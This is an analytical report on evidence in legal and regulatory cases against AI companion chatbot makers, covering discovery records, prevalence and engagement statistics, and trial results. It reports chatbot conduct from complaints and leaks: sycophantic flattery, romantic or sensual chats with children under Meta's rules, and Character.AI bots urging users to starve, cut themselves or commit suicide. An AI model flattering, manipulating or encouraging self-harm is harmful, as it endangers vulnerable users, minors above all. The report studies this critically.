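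According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts from users under 18. The minors' accounts hold the conversations that matter most to claims about children, and Character.AI did not announce what would happen to those accounts.

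### What Senator Hawley and the 42 states added

Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta a month before the FTC acted, after reports that the company's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges with children. He asked for every draft, edit and final version of those rules, entitled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Hawley, 2025). The edits may show that someone proposed banning such exchanges and someone else deleted the ban, which the final version would not show.

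Hawley's request is much narrower than the FTC's order. It covers only Meta and a few dangers, such as sexual role-play, self-harm and meetings in person, and it leaves out how long teenagers use the chatbots and what Meta earns from them. But it is more useful for tracing responsibility. Hawley asked who decided to change the rules, when and why, who else heard about it, and what then changed in the products. He also asked for anything staff had prepared for senior leadership on these risks, which would partly make up for the missing board papers.

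The FTC wants the statements that companies made to users and app stores. Hawley also asked for drafts of public statements and talking points, including those for Congress and the FTC itself. If a company cut an admission that its age controls often failed from a draft before publishing it, the deletion would be strong evidence in a deception case. Hawley also requested risk registers, the running lists in which staff rate each danger and record who is responsible for it.

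In 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states and others wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies. The copy that the Iowa Attorney General published is addressed to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Replika and Character Technologies. Such a letter is evidence of what a company knew, because the recipient can't later claim that nobody had raised the problem.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the subpoena on OpenAI for the coalition on 12 June 2026. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of the subpoena's subjects: advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, model sycophancy and company policies. Tech Times quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes the concerns seriously and intends "to engage constructively".

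The most important addition in the states' subpoena to OpenAI is sycophancy. The word doesn't appear in the FTC's order, so a company could leave sycophancy out of its response if it had never treated it as harmful and users rarely complained about it. Users may well not complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI can't leave sycophancy out of its response to the states. The FTC had already asked how companies trained, tested and instructed their models, so Tech Times goes too far in saying that regulators had never before formally examined how a model behaves.

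The FTC's order also covers older people. The FTC named the elderly as a vulnerable group when it authorised the study, but the order puts everyone aged 25 or over into a single category. A company could therefore answer every question about age without revealing how its chatbot affects lonely elderly users.

### The ten most informative records

The records are ranked by how many of the six questions can be answered from each one alone and by how hard each is to explain away. The ranking is for a claim of negligence or failure to warn. In a deception case, the drafts of public statements would move near the top.

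1. A dated decision to reject or postpone a tested fix. It can show that the company knew of the hazard, had a remedy and chose not to use it.
2. The launch review for the version that the injured person used. It brings together the test results, the company's own pass mark and the person who approved the release.
3. An A/B test that measured distress or heavy use as well as engagement. No other routine record is as good at separating the product's effect from problems that users already had.
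4. Risk papers for the board or chief executive, with the minutes. These establish what people at the top heard, and sometimes what they replied.
5. Incident reports and post-mortems from before the injury. Staff write them about real failures, and they usually record a cause and a proposed remedy.
6. Employees' written concerns, with the replies. A reply proves that somebody read the warning, and it may give the reason for ignoring it.
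7. Human review notes, with the access logs. They can prove that a particular person saw a particular user's conversation.
8. Classifier counts by age group and product version. A sharp rise after a new release suggests a link to the product, although a change in the classifier could produce the same rise.
9. Behaviour rules and rater guidelines, with every draft. They show what the company meant the chatbot to do, so it can't blame the behaviour on a malfunction.
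10. Complaint logs, with the record of what staff escalated. They are good evidence that users reported a problem, but people complain for many reasons and executives may never see the logs.

The list leaves out red-team reports because the important ones should appear in the launch review, along with what the company did about them. It also leaves out business plans and revenue figures because they mostly show motive, though a plaintiff would still want these and the red-team reports.

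### Why a rejected fix usually proves more than a warning

Two invented examples illustrate the records a developer might hold. In February, a researcher writes to a large mailing list that companions "could encourage unhealthy dependence". In June, a product manager closes a ticket about a reminder to take a break. According to the ticket, in a two-week test the reminder cut the number of teenagers chatting after midnight by a third and average daily use by 4%. The manager adds, "Not shipping, we'd miss the retention target."

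The February message proves very little. Perhaps nobody with authority read it, or those who did reasonably thought the danger remote or didn't know what to do about it. The defence that careful companies write things down is strong here.

That defence is much weaker against the June ticket. A company tests a remedy only after recognising a problem, and the test result shows that the problem was present in real users and that the remedy worked. It also shows what the company would have lost by adopting the remedy. The date shows that all this came before any later injury, and the manager's comment gives a reason unrelated to safety. The company's lawyer would have to dispute whether late-night chatting is really harmful and whether the manager had enough authority to speak for the company.

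Some safety measures are rejected for good reasons. A strict time limit could cut off a user in the middle of a crisis, and a classifier that catches more suicidal messages may also interrupt many people who are writing fiction. The company might also have had a better measure. This is why the FTC asks for the reasons as well as the rejected measures, and why an investigator should look for whatever the company did instead. Even if the company had a bad reason, that doesn't prove the rejected measure would have saved a particular person.

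A warning can also be stronger evidence than a decision if it is specific enough. A memo to the chief executive with transcripts showing that the current model encourages isolation in one in eight long conversations is better evidence than a decision to drop an untested idea. OpenAI's decision to launch its April 2025 update falls between these two. The company could have delayed the update, but its testers had only an impression that something was off. If they had measured the flattery before the launch and recommended a delay because of it, the decision to launch would be far harder to defend.

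## Reading usage and safety measurements

Lawyers on both sides of the AI companion cases will quote numbers, and an accurate number can still fail to support the claim it is quoted for. Four kinds of evidence are likely to matter. A prevalence estimate is the share of users or messages that show signs of a problem, such as suicidal planning. An engagement metric measures how much people use the product. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of the product and compares the results. A wellbeing study tracks outcomes such as loneliness, usually through questionnaires.

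### What OpenAI's prevalence figures count

The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of three problems in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million by February 2026 but gave no new shares. The 900 million column below assumes that the October 2025 shares still held.

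| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 900 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 0.03% |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total because some users show more than one sign. At 800 million users, the three groups together contain between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

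A weekly figure doesn't give a yearly total either. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were all different. OpenAI could narrow that range because it can link conversations to accounts.

The message shares are smaller than the user shares, much as Meta's prevalence figures were smaller than Béjar's survey results. The suicide figures also differ in scope, because the user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

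OpenAI wrote the definitions itself. Its emotional reliance category covers signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so someone who chats happily for four hours a day might not count. OpenAI warns that it is still refining its methods and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If a developer reports that distress among its users has halved, an investigator should ask it to apply the old definition to the new conversations before accepting the claim.

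### How many flags are wrong

Developers use classifiers to produce these estimates, and when a condition is rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, a hypothetical service might have a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) really show signs of suicidal planning. Its classifier might flag 90% of those users (its sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

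| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flags, 9,985 (88%) are wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of users flagged, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Here that gives (1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.15%, the correct figure. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true rate were 1.1% and the company still used 1%, its estimate would be 0.26%. OpenAI published neither error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far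 off its own 0.15% might be. The validation tests, in which people check samples of conversations by hand, are therefore worth requesting in discovery.

The same errors affect what a company can claim to have known about one person. In the example, a flagged user has a 12% chance of being a real case. That chance is well short of knowledge, but it is about 80 times the rate among all users, so a careful company might well look more closely at that user.

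If the classifier's results on separate conversations were independent, about 92% of users flagged twice would be real cases. In practice, its mistakes repeat, because a novelist writing about suicide, for example, may trigger it with every chapter. The repeated flags that the Raines allege would be more serious than a single flag, but how much more depends on how often OpenAI's system wrongly flags the same person more than once.

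Human reviewers can remove mistaken flags if there are few enough flags to read. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that uses automated systems and trained reviewers before OpenAI alerts someone the user has nominated. At the example's error rates, a service with 800 million users would generate about 9 million flags a week. Few companies could have people read them all, so someone has to set a threshold for review. The record of that choice may show how many real cases the company expected to miss.

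Long conversations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers by having a language model answer questions about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name. When a classifier checks each message separately, one positive result labels the whole conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, the chance of a wrong label is about 10% for a 10-message conversation and 63% for a 100-message one.

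A developer using this method could find more distress in long conversations even if there was none. Phang and colleagues pointed out this bias and adjusted for it in one analysis. For their study of real ChatGPT users, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

### Distressed users and faulty replies

People who are already distressed may turn to a chatbot for help, so OpenAI's figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

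The 0.15% figure shows that by October 2025, OpenAI knew that about a million people a week might be in a state where a bad reply could be dangerous. A jury in a negligence case may expect more care from a company that knows this.

Tests of the chatbot's replies provide more evidence about the product. OpenAI used automated evaluations on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations to score how well each model complied with the company's own standards. On suicide and self-harm, the October model scored 91% and the previous GPT-5 model 77%. The scores were 97% and 50% on emotional reliance, and 92% and 27% on psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

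So OpenAI had measured serious failures in a model it had already released. The scores don't show how often real users encountered those failures, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations. For real traffic, it reported an estimated 65% fall in faulty replies about suicide but not the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were faulty, agreeing 71% to 77% of the time.

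OpenAI published these results six months after Adam Raine's death, so they can't show what the company knew while he was alive, but internal records of earlier tests might.

### What engagement metrics leave out

Engagement metrics measure use precisely but are ambiguous evidence of harm. A common one divides a service's daily users by its monthly users. If 6 million people use a service on an average day and 20 million use it over a month, the average user opens it on about nine days out of 30. The ratio is the same whether everyone opens it on nine days or a quarter of users open it every day and the rest only twice.

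Session counts depend on how a company defines a session, and the FTC told companies to supply their definitions. An evening of on-and-off chatting is one session if the software waits for an hour of silence before ending a session, but could be six if it waits ten minutes. The 95th percentile for time spent doesn't show how long the heaviest users chat. Among 10 million users, 500,000 are above it, and the heaviest of them could be chatting for four hours a day or fourteen.

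Returning to a product often is not itself a harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Afterwards, 40 of 65 people in the word-game group (62%) said they had continued, compared with 14 of 65 (22%) in the chatbot group. If return visits proved dependence, these results would imply that word games are more dangerous than the chatbot. The trial is also some evidence that companions are not habit-forming for everyone, though people assigned to use a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out.

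### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

On 21 March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* announced two studies with the MIT Media Lab. One examined how people were already using ChatGPT, and the other was an experiment.

To study real use, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

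The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users because it was a pop-up that people could ignore and it appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started on phones.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI.

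The randomised comparisons found no significant effects. Separately, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The finding about heavy use is a correlation, because the researchers assigned only the version of the chatbot and participants chose how long to use it. Such a correlation could arise even if a chatbot had no effect on its users. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, 200 of whom were lonely before they signed up. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, and so do a tenth of the others. The heavy users are then 100 lonely people and 80 others, so 56% of them are lonely, compared with 12% of the light users.

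Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for people's starting scores, but they didn't eliminate it, because someone whose life gets worse during the month may chat more as a result.

Adjusting a randomised comparison for time spent can also mislead. In April 2025, Phang and colleagues reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing after controlling for usage time. But people decided how long to use their version after it was assigned, so this adjustment undoes part of the randomisation. The trial's revised abstract reports no significant effect of voice.

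The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. Everyone in it used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that without a group that didn't, it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of, say, the holidays. They compared versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, much shorter than some of the relationships described in the lawsuits.

OpenAI employees were among the researchers on both studies. By March 2025, the company therefore knew that heavy use was associated with signs of dependence and less socialising. It didn't know whether heavy use caused these problems, but it could have tested this, for example by offering a random half of its heaviest users a lower daily limit and checking whether they became less lonely.

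### Trials of warmer chatbots and longer-term studies

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmth directly in a larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

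The warmer versions made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, people who used them scored about 6 points higher than those who used the colder versions, both on sadness when conversations ended and on intention to seek AI companionship in future. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but that gap shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and Kirk and colleagues found that a typical model released in 2025 was close to that level.

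After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the group that had only one conversation suggests that emotional conversations left emotional health unchanged while political ones improved it, but the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

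The study randomly assigned which participants got a warm model, so it is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, but not that the attachment made people unwell, at least within a month and among ordinary adults.

Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not. But in another study, texting a companion every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

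In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent more messages to the chatbot had a larger drop in loneliness. Fang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but both results are correlations. People in the week-long study may have written more because they were enjoying the chatbot. A company that cites this result as proof of benefit makes the same mistake as a plaintiff who cites the MIT correlation as proof of harm.

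The longest recent study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of that association.

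The effect was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation, and early use had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. During the year, a user who lost touch with friends might have become unhappy and turned to the chatbot for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey, and they may have done better or worse than those who did.

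### An invented A/B test of a warmer model

A developer wants to know whether a warmer model would bring people back more often. For four weeks, it gives the warmer model to 100,000 randomly chosen adults and leaves another 100,000 with the existing one. In each group, 5,000 people also complete a questionnaire that scores their dependence on the chatbot from 0 to 100.

| Result | Existing model | Warmer model |
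|---|---|---|
| Users who returned in the fourth week | 40% | 44% |
| Average dependence score | 20 | 21 |
| Users with a score above 70 | 1% | 3% |

The company now knows that the warmer model brings people back, and it has good evidence that the model also increases dependence. Users didn't choose their version, so their earlier loneliness can't explain the gap in dependence, and with 5,000 answers in each group, chance is unlikely to explain it either. If the company had measured only whether people came back, the test would have looked like a success, as OpenAI's A/B tests of its April 2025 GPT-4o update did.

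The company doesn't know that the model has injured anyone. A high score on a questionnaire is a warning sign, and some of these users may also feel less lonely than before. The company should measure sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people, then again after three and six months. It should also test a fix, for example by giving another randomly chosen group a version of the warmer model that doesn't encourage people to keep talking. If dependence fell while the model remained popular, the company would have a remedy and a rough estimate of its effect on popularity.

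Anyone interpreting the result also needs to check who answered the questionnaire. If only people still using the app were asked, the warmer model may have kept lonely users who would otherwise have left. The average score would then rise without any individual becoming more dependent. Surveying everyone in the original groups, including those who have stopped using the app, would avoid this problem.

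Counts of distressed conversations in the two groups would be useful but easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer models made people more comfortable sharing personal information. More flags for suicidal thoughts might therefore mean that the warmer model led users to talk about thoughts they already had.

The test doesn't settle what would happen to teenagers, and the company shouldn't find out by giving them a model it suspects is harmful. It could instead give a random half of its teenage users a less warm version than their current one and see whether their dependence falls.

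### How averages hide harm to a few

The average dependence score rose by only one point, but it would have risen by the same amount if 98% of users' scores hadn't changed and 2% had risen by 50 points. The share of users scoring above 70 tripled, which suggests that something like this happened. An executive might reasonably dismiss a one-point rise in every user's score, but a 50-point rise in 2% of users' scores would affect 200,000 people if the company launched the model to 10 million.

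An average can stay the same while some people get much worse. If scores rose by 49 points for 2% of users and fell by one point for the other 98%, the average wouldn't change. Knox and colleagues don't weigh such harm against benefits to others. A court hearing one family's case will also be concerned with one person, whatever the product did for everyone else.

Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in real data. Warmth had no effect on average wellbeing, but over the month about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimated one additional person with this profile for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional conversations. The profile is a statistical category and not a diagnosis, so the figures don't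 mean that one user in 23 became ill.

Checking small groups of users can also produce false alarms. If a company checks 20 groups and accepts any result that chance would produce only one time in 20, it should expect about one false alarm even if the product affects nobody. The company can guard against this by writing a plan before the test that names the groups and the scores that would cause concern. Such a plan also makes it harder for the company to explain away a bad result.

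For rare harms, the size of the test matters most. If 0.15% of users show confirmed signs of suicidal planning in a week, a group of 100,000 will contain about 150 of them. If the other group contains 180, a fifth more, the difference could be due to chance. With a million people in each group, the same rise would be from 1,500 to 1,800, which would almost never happen by chance. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can usually detect such a difference. If it ran only the smaller test, an unclear result is not evidence that the model was safe.

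## What the records of Meta, Character.AI, Google and OpenAI show so far

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The public evidence of what these four companies knew consists of leaked and unsealed documents, executives' statements, staff interviews and a much larger number of allegations. Meta's documents are the most revealing, because New Mexico obtained its employees' emails through discovery. OpenAI's executives and staff have described events to reporters, but few of the messages behind their accounts are public. Almost nothing that Character.AI's staff wrote to one another is public.

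### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" set out, in more than 200 pages, what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Reuters revealed the rules in August 2025 (its article also ran in Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One permitted reply complimented an eight-year-old's body. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

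According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the rules. Reuters gave no date for the approval, so it may have come before or after Meta's safety staff objected to some romantic chatbots in early 2024. The approvers may therefore have overruled a warning or never heard one.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. It removed them only after Reuters asked about them. Stone admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to provide the revised document. A Meta representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals, not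 actual policy (*Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*).

Several departments had approved these passages, which makes it hard to accept that they were simply a mistake, although people do sign off long documents without reading every example. The reviewers' comments would show whether that happened here. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg in September 2025 to ask how staff added examples to the standards, who approved them and whether the red team used them. Markey (2025) also pointed out that Meta's rules contained repeated examples of chatbots talking to children, even though the company supposedly keeps children off its platforms. Whoever wrote those examples presumably expected some children to get onto the platforms anyway.

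Markey had warned Zuckerberg before. In a letter of 27 September 2023, he accused Meta of "rushing out a product prematurely" without considering the consequences for young people. Kevin Martin, a Meta vice-president, replied on 25 October, which shows that the company received the letter. Meta released its companion chatbots a few months later. The passage Markey quotes is too general to prove that anyone had foreseen romantic conversations.

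The standards are better evidence of a decision than of knowledge, because they don't record a warning or a case of harm.

### The emails in New Mexico's case

The emails and messages from early 2024 became public on 26 January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general filed them in the state's case against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main ones.

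| Date | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Creating under-18 romantic characters for adults is not "advisable or defensible" |
| In reply to Sinha | Antigone Davis, global safety head | Agrees that staff should push to block these characters, because "it sexualizes minors" |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name the filing redacts | Zuckerberg thinks Meta should block explicit chats for at least younger teenagers, and romantic under-18 characters for adults |
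| 20 February 2024 | Reuters names no author (a meeting summary) | Zuckerberg wants Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romance chatbots that under-18s may use |
| Reuters gives no date | Nick Clegg, head of global policy | Sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions |

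Sinha and Davis were worried about adults having romantic conversations with characters presented as minors, so their emails are weak evidence that Meta knew about the danger of teenagers having romantic conversations with chatbots. Clegg's email is much better evidence. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash. Clegg was one of Meta's most senior executives until he left in early 2025, so a plaintiff would have a good chance of attributing his awareness to the company. If he wrote before the chatbots came out in early 2024, Meta released them despite his warning.

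In the March messages, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". The leaders of the generative AI group refused, "stating Mark decision". Records like this, in which staff propose a specific fix and somebody with power over the product rejects it, are often the most valuable kind. The messages that Reuters quotes don't include the reason for the decision, or any test of how well the controls would have worked.

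Zuckerberg's part in the refusal is less certain. The employee was repeating what the group's leaders had said about him, and leaders sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing. Testimony from those leaders, or a message from Zuckerberg, would settle whether he made the decision.

### Meta's reply to the emails

Stone accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even those documents "clearly show" Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-18 characters for romance.

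Meta is right about the adults. According to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with Sinha and Davis, and omitting this would be unfair to him. Meta's reply is less convincing about teenagers. As Reuters puts it, Zuckerberg's reported view covered "explicit" conversations and "at least younger teens". It didn't cover romantic conversations with any teenager, or perhaps explicit ones with older teenagers, and New Mexico complains about both.

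Meta's argument defends Zuckerberg's decision but also concedes part of what he knew. If he ordered staff in February 2024 to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users, then he understood by that date that the chatbots might have explicit conversations with them. The argument also raises the question of whether staff followed the order. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages.

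Stone did not mention parental controls in the statement. Another Meta representative told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that the company had announced plans for more controls in October 2025. In January 2026, 22 months after the employees' messages about the refusal, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until the new version was ready. Staff had asked for parents to be able to switch the chatbot off, not just see that their child was using it.

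The New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta in March 2026 doesn't show what jurors thought of any of this. The emails Reuters describes contain no figures for how many teenagers had romantic or sexual conversations with the chatbots, or what happened to them afterwards. Clegg may have seen such figures when he predicted how teenagers would use the product, or he may have been guessing.

### The chatbots that Google would not release

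Before they founded Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google that the company refused to release because of safety concerns. They left, frustrated by what they saw as red tape, Harrison Dupré reports in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*. This history is central to the Kentucky Attorney General's argument that the founders knew their product was dangerous. The complaint names two Google systems, Meena and LaMDA, and alleges that Google judged Meena too dangerous to release and that De Freitas knew this.

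The dates in Kentucky's argument about LaMDA are inconsistent. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that LaMDA seemed to be sentient. Kentucky alleges that Google's executives then decided not to release it, and that Character.AI's founders left "despite that knowledge" to start their own company. But according to the same complaint, they founded the company in 2021, so they can't have left because of a decision Google made the following year, or learned of it as Google employees. They could have read public reports of the controversy before they launched their product on 16 September 2022.

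Kentucky's case on this point is therefore stronger when it relies only on Meena and the founders' own statements. When an interviewer asked Shazeer on 13 April 2023 why Google hadn't released LaMDA, he replied that "large companies have concerns around launching products that can say anything". He said a startup could move faster, and that he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can".

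Shazeer clearly knew that Google, a more cautious company, had held back from releasing the technology. He described the concern as one of weighing a company's risk against its possible gain, which sounds more like risk to Google's business than to a child. The complaint also asserts that he publicly acknowledged Google's view that the technology was "too dangerous to release", but the interview it quotes is milder.

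The complaint also cites a paper on LaMDA dated 10 February 2022. Kentucky alleges that the founders endorsed minimum safety objectives in it, then launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing the work needed to meet them. The allegation is worth investigating because a lawyer can take the objectives from the public paper and look for each one in Character.AI's launch review, or find out that the company never carried one out.

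Google's files should contain its reasons for holding back the chatbots, which would be good evidence of what Google knew. Those reasons would count against Character.AI only if its founders knew of them. That is likely, since the founders built the system, but it still needs proof.

### The DeepMind paper and the $2.7 billion deal

In April 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on the dangers of persuasive AI by 20 current and former researchers. Its main warnings, according to Harrison Dupré, were that chatbots that win trust through flattery or simulated empathy pose a particularly high risk, that children and adolescents are easier to manipulate than adults, and that a user could be "persuaded to take their own life". About four months later, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both founders back to Google, along with 30 other employees.

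The paper came out two months after Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024, so it can't prove that Google foresaw the danger while he was using Character.AI. It is relevant to the August deal, because by then people whose job at Google was to study such risks had described this one in detail. Under the reasoning in the *Bank of New England* case, what they knew could count as Google's knowledge.

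A plaintiff would still need to show that the people who approved the payment knew of the research. Harrison Dupré asked Google whether its leaders had known of it before the deal and whether they had done a comprehensive safety review of Character.AI. Google declined to answer either question. Buyers usually investigate a company before paying billions for its technology, so records may exist of what Google asked and what Character.AI told it.

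Google can present the paper as responsible research, since a company that wanted to hide the danger would hardly have put its name on a paper about it. Because the paper was public, Character.AI and every other developer could also have read its warnings from April 2024 onwards.

Google told Harrison Dupré that it and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. A spokesman repeated in October 2026 that Google had played no part in developing the products. Nolan reports that the families' lawyers had argued that the founders developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA at Google. Both accounts can be true, since the two engineers could have taken their expertise to a new company without Google helping to build its products.

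Still, "unrelated" is an odd description of Character.AI, since Google had licensed its technology and hired its founders. Google had also named Character.AI its "Best with AI" app of 2023, which parents may have taken as a recommendation. Shazeer now helps lead the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It is unclear whether a court would attribute to Google what he had learned at Character.AI before he returned.

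### Kentucky's complaint without the redactions

Kentucky filed its complaint in January 2026 with many passages blacked out. On 7 October the attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the full text and shared it with Reuters. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the newly visible passages.

Most of Kentucky's examples are conversations that the state dates to 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and urged them to stop eating. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children.

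These transcripts are disturbing evidence of what the product could do, but they don't show that anyone at the company knew. A company can store a conversation for years without any employee reading it. Horwitz also reports that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. The redacted complaint describes some of them as threads "found between users and Character.AI chatbots", which suggests real customers, but an investigator testing the product would also be a user. Kentucky will need to establish whether the chats came from customers or investigators, because a test would show only that the hazard existed.

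Horwitz's account includes a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves. Unlike the other items in the account, the email is a record of something the company was told, seven months before it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. It would be stronger evidence with the support ticket's history, which might show who opened the email, whether they passed it on and what reply the user got.

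Horwitz quotes no memo or message by Character.AI's own staff, but some of the other redacted passages probably relied on the company's data. Shortly before one long redacted passage, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI tracks usage by age group, including declared minors and children under 13. Another passage, in a part of the complaint about age checks, is redacted after the words "As of March 2025".

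Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. In December 2025 it told the television programme *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", a statement Kentucky calls deceptive. To prove the deception, the state would want internal records of what the company gave up, or refused to give up, for safety.

Other states may already hold some of these records. Several began investigating Character.AI after the Setzer lawsuit, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. These are suspicions rather than findings, but they suggest that the states have seen more than the public has.

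### What OpenAI's staff knew before April 2025

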